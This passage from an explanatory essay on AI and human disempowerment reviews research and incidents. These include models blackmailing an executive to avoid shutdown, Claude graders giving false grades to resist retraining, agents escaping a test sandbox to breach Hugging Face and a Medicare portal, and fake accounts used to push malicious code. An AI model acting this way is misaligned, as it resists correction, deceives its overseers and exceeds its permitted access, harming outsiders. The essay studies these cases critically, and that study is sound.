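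It is also hard to tell how often an AI did the hiring. Mehta and Deshkumar traced about a third of the listings to software channels, but a person could also have used these, and the site labelled all of these requesters "human". In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 task listings from the end of May. Only 72 carried a label naming an agent or bot, and these came from 20 displayed names. More than half of the 779 listings had already been cancelled.

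YeckehZaare focused mainly on what workers had to do to prove they had finished. About half the listings required action in the physical world, 37% required photographs and 31% required proof of identity. Physical action was more common in listings labelled as coming from agents (75%) than in those labelled human (45%). This fits the idea that agents mainly lack bodies, but the sample is too small and the labels too unreliable to confirm it. The listings also don't record how requesters treated anyone who took a job.

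People sought out these jobs and could ignore them, so none of this resembles slavery. But the site shows that software can recruit people without owning or threatening them, and someone who delivers a parcel need not know what it is for. An agent might also lie. In a safety test that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4, with a researcher's help, got a worker on the gig-work site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. An AI that needed human labour for a task people would refuse could try such lies, or blackmail, long before it could hold anyone captive.

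### Human masters with AI guards

People might also use AI to subjugate other people. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state. Coup leaders have needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, and those people could refuse. If AI systems did their jobs, coup leaders would no longer need their cooperation.

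The report describes three dangers. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a hidden loyalty, which those systems might then build into their successors. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. As with Kaczynski's elite, an AI's obedience to its owner would not protect other people. The report proposes that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, that auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that no single group control the strongest systems.

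A coup of this kind would leave most people dominated and without a say in government, but not necessarily enslaved. Rulers with machines to fight, farm and build for them might have little use for their subjects' labour and would no longer depend on their consent.

But human rulers can want things from people that a machine has no reason to want. Some have kept servants as a mark of rank, forced people into sex, or enjoyed cruelty. Cheaper robots would not remove these motives, because they depend on the victim being human. If rulers held people for such purposes and gave them no way out, that would be slavery. I would not count it as enslavement by AI, because humans would own the slaves and use machines to guard them.

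### Willing servants

In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, a book extract published by Live Science, the biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026) suggests that a superintelligence would not need force. He imagines a machine of middling ability working out that it could trick people into serving it. They would generate more power, make more chips, mine rare earths and put their weapons under its control, while believing that the machines served them. Stock adds that people already do these things, often working late into the night, and that they are "pretty cheap too".

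This is a more believable account of how people might lose power than a slave camp, because willing workers need no guards. But it is not slavery, because the people who build data centres work for wages, mostly for companies that other people own, and can resign. Their work makes AI more powerful, but that doesn't mean an AI is directing it. It could become slavery if an AI used deception to gain an owner's control over people, since the Bellagio–Harvard Guidelines list deception among the usual means of enslavement. Misleading people about who benefits from their work, without gaining that control, would be fraud or manipulation.

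Stock's argument is weaker as a reason to expect safety. He asks why a superintelligence would want to get rid of such good servants, but then describes how it could. It would wait a century while people built robots able to do everything humans do, then switch itself off and let people starve because they had forgotten how to live without it. Stock doesn't expect this, but once those robots existed, the AI would no longer need its human servants.

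## How current AI systems weigh human interests

Once machines can do everything people do, an AI's treatment of people would depend largely on whether it cares about them. Nobody can measure how much a future system will care, but researchers have tested how existing language models answer questions about the value of human lives, how they judge people's work, and what they do when harming someone would help them finish a task. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

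### Choosing between lives

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues wanted to know whether language models merely repeat opinions from their training text or have consistent values of their own. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), they showed models two written outcomes at a time, such as receiving some money or saving several people from a fatal illness, and made them pick one. They assumed that each outcome has an average utility μ to the model, with some random variation σ around it. The chance that the model picks x over y is then

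P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the two averages are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. If they differ by as much as the square root, it picks the better one 84% of the time. A single set of utilities explained the choices of more capable models better than those of weaker ones, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models' values become more coherent as their abilities grow.

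*Utility Engineering* calculated exchange rates between lives by assuming that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of people saved. If saving N people in Japan has a utility of 2.3 + ln N, and saving N people in the United States has a utility of ln N, then one Japanese life counts for as much as ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. This is roughly the rate the paper reported for GPT-4o. By the same method, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Because of the logarithm, small errors in the estimated utilities can change these rates a lot. In this example, overestimating the difference between the two utilities by 0.7 would double the exchange rate.

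Coherent answers don't prove that a model has values of its own, since a model that imitated one consistent person would also answer coherently. The results also depend on how researchers ask. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that small changes in format could alter the values models appeared to hold. When they let GPT-4o say it had no preference between lives in different countries, it usually did.

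A tie-break alone would not produce a rate of ten to one, because a model that weighted all lives equally should still save two people rather than one, whatever their nationality. So the forced choices probably reflect a bias in GPT-4o's answers. They are much weaker evidence that GPT-4o would sacrifice Americans if it could, because the experiment recorded answers to questions it would normally decline to answer.

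### A shared taste for machine-written text

A model could also disadvantage people without judging what their lives are worth. Walter Laurito and colleagues tested this in *AI-AI Bias* (2024), published in *PNAS* in 2025. They based the test on studies of job discrimination in which employers see similar applications from people of different apparent backgrounds. Language models had to choose between products, academic papers or films based on two descriptions, one written by a person and one by a language model. For products and papers, the models mostly chose the option described by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Laurito and colleagues warned of "implicit discrimination against humans in general" if AI agents make hiring or buying decisions.

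A modest bias could have a large effect when repeated. Suppose AI systems prefer the machine-written application in 60% of otherwise equal comparisons, and an applicant must win three comparisons in a row to get a job. An applicant with a machine-written application who faces only human-written ones would get the job 22% of the time, compared with 6% for an applicant with a human-written application who faces only machine-written ones.

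Preferring machine-written text is unfair only if that text is no better than human-written text. Laurito and colleagues therefore had people make the same choices for comparison. In their published reply to a critic, Z. Yu, they again discussed the choice of datasets and human judges. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the data and found no detectable preference for a model's own writing over that of other models, which counts against self-preference as an explanation.

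This looks more like a shared preference for a style of writing than a preference for machines themselves. People could protect themselves by having a model rewrite their applications, but they would then need one AI's help to be judged fairly by another.

### Blackmail in a fictional office

In June 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment on 16 models from several developers. In its best-known scenario, a model handling email for a fictional company learned from the messages that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and most of the models cancelled the alert that would have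 brought help.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints the researchers' conclusion that this behaviour came from "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. The researchers also said they knew of no such case in real use.

Some of the models' written reasoning closely resembles the argument from instrumental convergence. One model, instructed to serve American interests, reasoned that "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability". It acknowledged that its plan could count as blackmail, called this an ethical grey area and went ahead. Thorstad had taken comfort from GPT-4o's ability to recognise a monstrous plan in conversation, but in these runs recognising that a plan was dubious did not stop the model from carrying it out.

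Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived. The researchers had put emails about the affair and the shutdown in the same inbox, and left the model few other ways to avoid being shut down. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, compared research on scheming AI with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which scientists read too much into striking anecdotes.

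Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was in a test. What a model writes about its beliefs may not be what drives its behaviour, but this result makes it hard to dismiss the blackmail as playing along in a test where nobody would get hurt. The scenarios show that models could do serious harm under pressure. The blackmail rates are not estimates of how often this would happen in an ordinary office, where an agent rarely comes across, at the same time, plans to shut it down and a secret it could use to stop them.

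### Teaching a model the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's later investigation of this behavior, concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model did not use tools. When a model acted as an agent in an unfamiliar situation, it fell back on the text it was first trained on, which included a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines. The researchers think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if it were playing a different character.

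This explanation partly supports the critics, since the AI may have resorted to blackmail more because it was following a storyline than because it had a settled wish to survive. But an agent that acts out storylines would still be dangerous if the emails in a real inbox resembled one.

Kutasov and colleagues compared several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 by measuring how often the model did harm in staged tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

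| Extra training | Average rate of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much text of this second kind | about 1% |
| A much smaller set of chats advising people on ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little. Training on the advice chats worked with about 1/28 as much text as the largest set of examples, even though the person in them faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Before training, a Claude model had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%.

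In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of the documents also lasted through later reward-based training.

Training on near-copies of the test carried over poorly to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. The company's public summary, also called *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. This is weak evidence of real improvement in Haiku 4.5, because it too had trained on near-copies. It is better evidence for later models, although Kutasov and colleagues concede that their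 methods cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

### Disobeying for people's sake

A model that stops blackmailing people may still fail them in other ways. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in 14 models from six developers. They distinguished harmful compliance, where a model helps a user do wrong, from cases where a model follows its own motives against its instructions.

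One simulation tested whether models would tamper with records for a founder who was closing his company and hiding a payment to himself from investors. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The models that complied gave the investors' interests too little weight against the founder's orders.

In another run, GPT-5.5 warned the investors without the founder's knowledge. Lynch and colleagues count this as a failure too. The model could have been wrong about the founder, and under OpenAI's published rules, its models should refuse in such cases rather than enforce the law themselves.

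The clearest conflict between caring about people and obeying them came from a grading task. Claude models read transcripts in which another Claude had refused an order, either to help with mass surveillance or to run an experiment meant to distress AI systems. The graders only had to record whether it had followed the order, so the correct grade was "non-compliant". When told that this grade would train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong grade in 86% of calls. When told that the correct grade would encourage refusals instead, it was wrong in 17%. The rates for Claude Opus 4.8 were 74% and 3%.

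Stricter definitions reduced the problem, and many graders declined to answer when given the option, but some still gave a false grade. With the original definition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27% of calls even though it could decline.

Someone worried about surveillance might sympathise with these models, because they were protecting people or other AI systems from what they considered mistreatment. But they did it by misleading the developers whose job was to correct them. If their values were slightly wrong, the same behaviour would protect the error from correction. A powerful system that behaved this way would dominate people in Pettit's sense, however kind it was. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking developers on these results, because they chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as moral.

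In some of its written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8 treated the grade as something that would affect its own future. Lynch and colleagues quote one transcript in which it described a "non-compliant" grade as "training future versions of me to avoid doing what I just did". In others, it objected only that the grade would discourage an AI from refusing harmful requests. This is evidence that a model can consider how training will shape later models and change an answer as a result, but not that it can carry out a lasting plan.

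### Hostility, indifference or persistence

In 2026, AI agents harmed outsiders who had not agreed to take part in any experiment. In the most prominent case, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, the agents were trying to cheat on the test, and OpenAI had weakened their usual refusals for it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents reached other companies' customers. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in late June, but the staff on duty decided that they did not need to stop the test.

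In June another OpenAI agent, researching public spending on medicines, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent tried different ways of getting the information and reached files that were not public. Investigators had found no evidence that it saw personal information. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by writing to a general mailbox.

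Anthropic found four incidents of its own, all during hacking tests from the same outside supplier. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents.

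None of these accounts describes a hostile agent, meaning one that wants to hurt someone or does so even when this does nothing for its task. The agents were trying to get test answers or data, and the harm was a means or a side effect. Lynch and colleagues mention a case that looks more personal, in which an autonomous agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. But the agent was trying to make him change his mind.

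Excessive persistence fits the breaches better. Training rewards agents for finishing tasks, and an agent that treats an access restriction as one more obstacle will sometimes finish tasks that others give up on. OpenAI's o1 had already behaved this way when its target in a security test failed to start. But persistence does not explain everything, because even a stubborn human researcher who found a government portal locked would usually stop out of respect for the owner's wishes.

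The agent's lack of restraint looks like indifference, at least while it was working. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes knowing what an action would do to others from letting that knowledge affect the choice. A model that has spent a long time trying to get past an obstacle may give the consequences little weight, even if it could explain them well. The essay cites the recent incidents as some evidence of this. If this is right, teaching models more facts about ethics would help less than training them to stop and consider other people partway through a task.

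The Claude incidents are weaker evidence of indifference, because a model that believed it was in a simulation had no reason to think it was harming anyone. But Anthropic seems at first to have dismissed the incidents too readily. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company wrote to Congress that the incidents reflected the configuration error and were not evidence of "misaligned goals", and later walked the letter back. The error explains how Claude reached the internet, but it does not by itself explain why the model carried on if there were signs that the systems were real.

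The Medicare agent had no such excuse if it was just doing research on the internet. Still, the portal held statistics, so the case shows disregard for an owner's permission more than for anyone's life. The agent resembles a firm that drains a marsh without thinking about the frogs, although in this case those affected could complain.

### From current models to later ones

Small tests can miss rare behaviour. If a model behaves well in all 20 runs of a scenario, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a failure. At that rate, a model given a million tasks a day would fail about ten times a day. These estimates hold only if the test resembles real use and the model does not behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

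Models often suspect that they are being tested. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. In 12 of the 20, it remarked that the situation might be a test. It interfered in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. Twenty runs are too few to show whether suspicion affected its behavior.

OpenAI found that by the end of one kind of training, a model's reasoning about tests and rewards had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in a safety test. A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better, because it may recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following dangerous instructions.

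Even encouraging test results are hard to interpret. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models detecting that they were in a test. Only improved training would give much reason to trust them outside tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues more generally that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the tests.

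In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed, and that the misalignment it knew about would probably do little harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

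The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions.

The limited abilities of current models will become less reassuring as models improve. Evidence about their motives could stay valid for longer, but Anthropic says that both abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. No test can safely recreate the situation that matters most, in which an AI really could overpower everyone.

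Researchers have to judge how well good behaviour carries over from one situation to another. Kutasov and colleagues studied this by training models on one kind of case and testing them on a very different kind. Opus 4.5 did much better than Sonnet 4.5, so training can make a difference. But the change both models faced was far smaller than going from managing an office inbox to controlling a civilisation.

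## Losing influence without any machine deciding it

Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, people could still lose control of civilisation, because owners might keep asking AI to do things that people do now. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how ordinary competition could lead AI to replace people in the economy, culture and government a little at a time, without any seizure of power. Moravec thought governments could protect people from competition with robots, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments would change too.

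### Why institutions mostly serve people

The argument makes six claims:

1. Markets, governments and other large social systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep the systems that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
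4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

*Gradual Disempowerment* rests mainly on the idea that institutions serve people because they depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues think this is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without that dependence. For the same reason, the evidence for what happens when it disappears has to come from partial cases. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong post says the argument needs more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, which is a fair criticism.

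### Work and spending

In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. People therefore do most of the producing and most of the buying. Someone who buys a coffee usually pays with money earned by working, and the farmers, hauliers and baristas who supply it want to earn money too, so none of them has to care about the customer. If AI did the work, strikes would lose their force, and money would no longer flow mainly to workers, so their wishes would have less effect on what firms produced.

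Managers who preferred human staff might not be able to keep them. If a rival used AI to choose suppliers and set prices faster and better, the managers would have to copy the rival or lose customers. Either way, people would make fewer of the industry's decisions. A firm can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train, and employers pay no social security contributions for software. Expectations could speed up the change, because students who think AI will soon do accountants' work have less reason to study accounting, which leaves firms with fewer accountants to hire and more reason to use AI.

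Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. People stay well off, perhaps through investments or state payments, but their share of economic influence shrinks. Rapid growth could hide this for years. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy or because supplying goods for humans is no longer profitable. Food could become unaffordable even if entertainment were almost free. In Bales's terms, relative disempowerment is disenfranchisement alone, while absolute disempowerment also involves incapacitation.

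### Culture without human carriers

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and stories as variants that compete to spread. Until now, all of these have needed people to carry them. A recipe or a way of settling quarrels spread partly because it helped the people who used it, and a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This need for people limited harmful beliefs only loosely, since people have killed and starved for what they believed. That limit would weaken further if AI systems wrote most of what people read, chose who saw it and learned from one another's output.

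An early case is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became part of later models' training data. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. The harm was small. The case shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one model to another through human culture, but because people did most of the spreading, it doesn't show that culture can function without them.

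People might enjoy a culture made mostly by machines. AI companions can offer unlimited patience and affection, which people cannot. Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with the position of Indigenous peoples in North America today, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but whose cultures have little influence in the states around them. A culture that changes faster would also give people less time to learn what to distrust. Societies took decades to become wary of spam and online radicalisation, and AI could produce new kinds of manipulation much more quickly.

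### States that no longer need their citizens

Governments need money, soldiers and officials, and most have had to get all three from their own people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped spread schooling and political rights, because educated workers made the country richer and motivated soldiers fought better. AI could supply the revenue and draft the laws, which might become too complicated for citizens to follow without AI's help. It could also do the policing, so that elected governments and coup leaders would no longer depend on officers who can refuse orders.

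David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He thinks democracy spread because it made countries stronger, so competition between them could also undo it. Citizens without jobs would have little to do except campaign for a bigger share of what AI produced. A state can tolerate protesters who block roads when most people have to be at work the next day. Duvenaud thinks it might collapse if 30% or 40% of the population could protest full time, and that governments would restrict civil liberties to prevent this.

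Being needed protects people only if they can withhold what others need from them, and other things can protect people too. Plantation owners in the American South needed their slaves and still treated them terribly, because the slaves could not safely refuse to work. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously, because they vote and have families who care about them.

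The closest existing comparison is with "rentier states", whose governments live mainly on oil or similar income. These governments have less reason to bargain with taxpayers and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent much of their oil income on subsidies, services and public jobs for citizens while giving them little say in government. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, is therefore wrong to group them with Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty because their governments do not need them. The comparison supports a warning about lost influence better than one about poverty. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so it may matter a great deal whether democracy comes first.

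An invented example shows how workers could lose bargaining power as a state grew richer. At each step, the state collects less tax on wages and more from automated firms. Suppose half of all workers threaten a year-long strike to win a concession that would cost the government 15 units. The strike would halve that year's revenue from taxes on wages but leave the automated firms running.

| Step | Tax on wages | Tax on automated firms | Total revenue | Revenue a strike would cost | Share of total |
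|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 30 | 25% |
| 3 | 40 | 120 | 160 | 20 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 20 | 220 | 240 | 10 | 4.2% |
| 5 | 5 | 395 | 400 | 2.5 | 0.6% |

In the first three steps, conceding costs the government less than the strike would. From the fourth step on, refusing costs less, even though the government is more than twice as rich as it was at the start. By the fifth step, the concession would take less than 4% of revenue. Citizens might still get it, but as a gift that the government could take back. If the government also spent 200 of its 400 units on income support, it could threaten to cut off the money the strikers live on, when their strike would cost it only 2.5 units.

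The example leaves out workers whose jobs matter more than their taxes. A few hundred people who keep the power grid running might have more leverage than a million others, until AI could do their jobs too. The example also leaves out elections, which let voters remove a government without withholding anything from it. Elections would still protect people as long as officials counted the votes honestly and soldiers accepted the result. But a government that no longer depended on its citizens would have less to lose by ignoring them.

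### How one loss speeds another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and public opinion can influence one another in harmful ways as easily as in helpful ones. The state might restrain the economy, and public opinion might restrain the state, but companies can also use their money to influence both. The tobacco industry spent decades shaping laws and attitudes to smoking this way. Companies that profit from replacing workers could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising, win looser rules, and spend the extra profit on more of both.

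Remedies can also move the problem somewhere else. If the state taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state instead of on wages. If the state then polices AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they read and believe. Giving voters more direct control would reduce the state's power, but AI-made culture would then have more influence on policy through its effect on what voters want.

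*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral begins with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. Distorted values lead to bad politics, bad politics to weak economic regulation, and weak regulation to faster adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. It also says that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but it cites a 2014 source, which is too early to have measured most of these effects. The process could plausibly start with culture, but the tax example shows that it could also start with wages.

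Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, taxing its revenues and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because firms would profit by evading them and countries that adopted them alone would fall behind. They add that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

### What people already hand over

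In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud looked for an individual version of this loss in conversations with Claude. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic. The four call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

An AI could disempower someone who is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. It might convince them that the forest is scrubland, or press them into ranking jobs above nature when they would not otherwise do so. Or they might see the forest clearly and value it, but ask the AI to write their letter to the council and send one that misstates their view. Losing a skill is not disempowerment by itself, so a sailor who forgets how to steer by the stars but has satellite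 navigation is no less empowered. A prisoner who understands the situation and acts on their own values is also empowered in this sense.

Sharma and colleagues sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, over 95% of its grades came within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A person's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, as when a user asks the AI to judge who is right in a quarrel.

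The most common severe problem was the potential to distort users' beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude agreed with users that they were the target of elaborate conspiracies. Clear signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Some of these users regretted sending romantic or family messages that Claude had drafted. A typical complaint was "it wasn't me". At 100 million conversations a day, the 0.076% rate would mean 76,000 severe cases daily.

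The problem was most common in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with this potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed. Users rated these conversations more favorably than average, but gave much lower ratings to those in which they had acted against their values. A developer who trained models only on such ratings could make the problem worse.

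These rates come from one company's product and are probably too low, because few people return to a conversation to say that they regret following its advice. Even from perfect figures, we could infer little about whether humanity is losing influence over its institutions, because a worker could understand that AI is replacing her, object to it, and be powerless to stop it. Sharma and colleagues connect the rates to this wider loss of influence by proposing that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win while the humans in them mostly pass on what the AI suggests, important work could stop reflecting human values even though people still appeared to be doing it.

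### An adviser that can only talk

An AI that only gives advice seems safe, because its user can always ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, shows mathematically how that freedom could shrink. Someone who asks an assistant for driving directions may find it usually right and stop checking. A year later they follow every turn and could not work out the route alone, although nobody has forced them to do anything. Oberman represents reliance by ε, the share of the user's behaviour that follows the advice:

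εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ)

Here η is how much a message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades without encouragement. Each round, the adviser can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less useful one that does. The adviser earns the user's approval for each message, and in the model users who rely on it more also approve of it more. An adviser that maximises approval may therefore build reliance without wanting power.

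Oberman's numerical example assumes that reliance does not fade. A reliance-building message loses 0.1 units of approval now and raises reliance from zero to 1%, which adds 0.01 units in every later round. The adviser gives each round 5% less weight than the one before. With that weighting, the later gains total about 0.097 units in a 15-round session, which is too little to make up for the initial loss, but about 0.102 in a 16-round session, which is enough. If the relationship never ended, the adviser's best strategy would be to build reliance for 64 rounds, until the user followed the advice about 47% of the time, and then give only the most helpful answers. An adviser that discounted each round by only 1% would continue building reliance until it reached about 90%.

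Testing the adviser once before release would not prevent this, because reliance grows afterwards and each message can look harmless. Oberman finds that an outside limit on reliance would preserve some of the user's control, and that wiping the adviser's memory often enough would remove its incentive to build reliance. Neither would undo harm already done, such as a bad investment the adviser recommended, and both would make a good adviser less useful. Like Pettit, Oberman counts the adviser's power over the user even if the adviser never uses it.

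The model omits an important defence against losing influence, which is that people often use advice to make a better plan of their own. Its users either follow the advice or do what they would have done anyway. A real driver told to turn left may infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. The model also omits the loss of skills through disuse, which would make the loss of influence worse. Its result depends on how strongly reliance raises approval. Sharma and colleagues' finding about approval fits Oberman's assumption that reliance does raise it, but nobody has measured the strength of the effect.

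### Loyal AI, shares and votes

A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* asks whether people would still lose power if everyone had an AI that faithfully represented them. Such an AI could read every proposed law, warn its user about the long-term effects and negotiate with other people's AI systems. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. An AI that carried out people's wishes better than they could themselves would increase their effective control.

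Loyal AI advice would not by itself end the competition. If a factory owner's rival is replacing its staff, the owner's AI may correctly advise doing the same, and every other owner's AI may give the same advice. Everyone could then follow good advice and end up with a result that few of them wanted. AI representatives, which Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing, might help people agree on common limits. Success would depend on whether most people had representatives as capable as those of large companies and governments, and whether the law let them act.

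People might also live on dividends and state payments after wages disappear, as many pensioners do now. Wiblin asked Duvenaud why all the profits wouldn't flow back to humans if humans own the AI systems. Duvenaud pointed to the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. But he conceded that people might keep "some small rent forever" and that he had no decisive argument against it.

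A small difference in returns could matter more than who starts with more wealth. Suppose humans hold 90% of wealth and earn 5% a year, while AI systems control the other 10% and earn 10%. If both sides reinvest everything, humans hold only half of the total after 47 years, although they are about ten times as rich as before. People could match the higher returns by letting AI manage their money, but then they would own the wealth without deciding how it was used.

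In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, jesswhittles points out that a basic income gives people money but not power. Duvenaud adds that people living on a fixed state fund would be like baby birds in a nest, where food for one means less for the others. They would have reasons to want their neighbours to have less influence, which would weaken support for free speech and equal rights. He admits that the argument fails if people can persuade the state to enlarge the fund.

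The aristocrats' decline did not leave most of them destitute, and it benefited nearly everyone else. Some people therefore think that a flourishing AI civilisation could matter more than continued human control. Duvenaud replies that if people keep control, they can still choose to create such a civilisation, whereas competition might produce beings that only multiply. This is a good reason to keep the choice open, but it will not persuade anyone who expects humans to choose badly.

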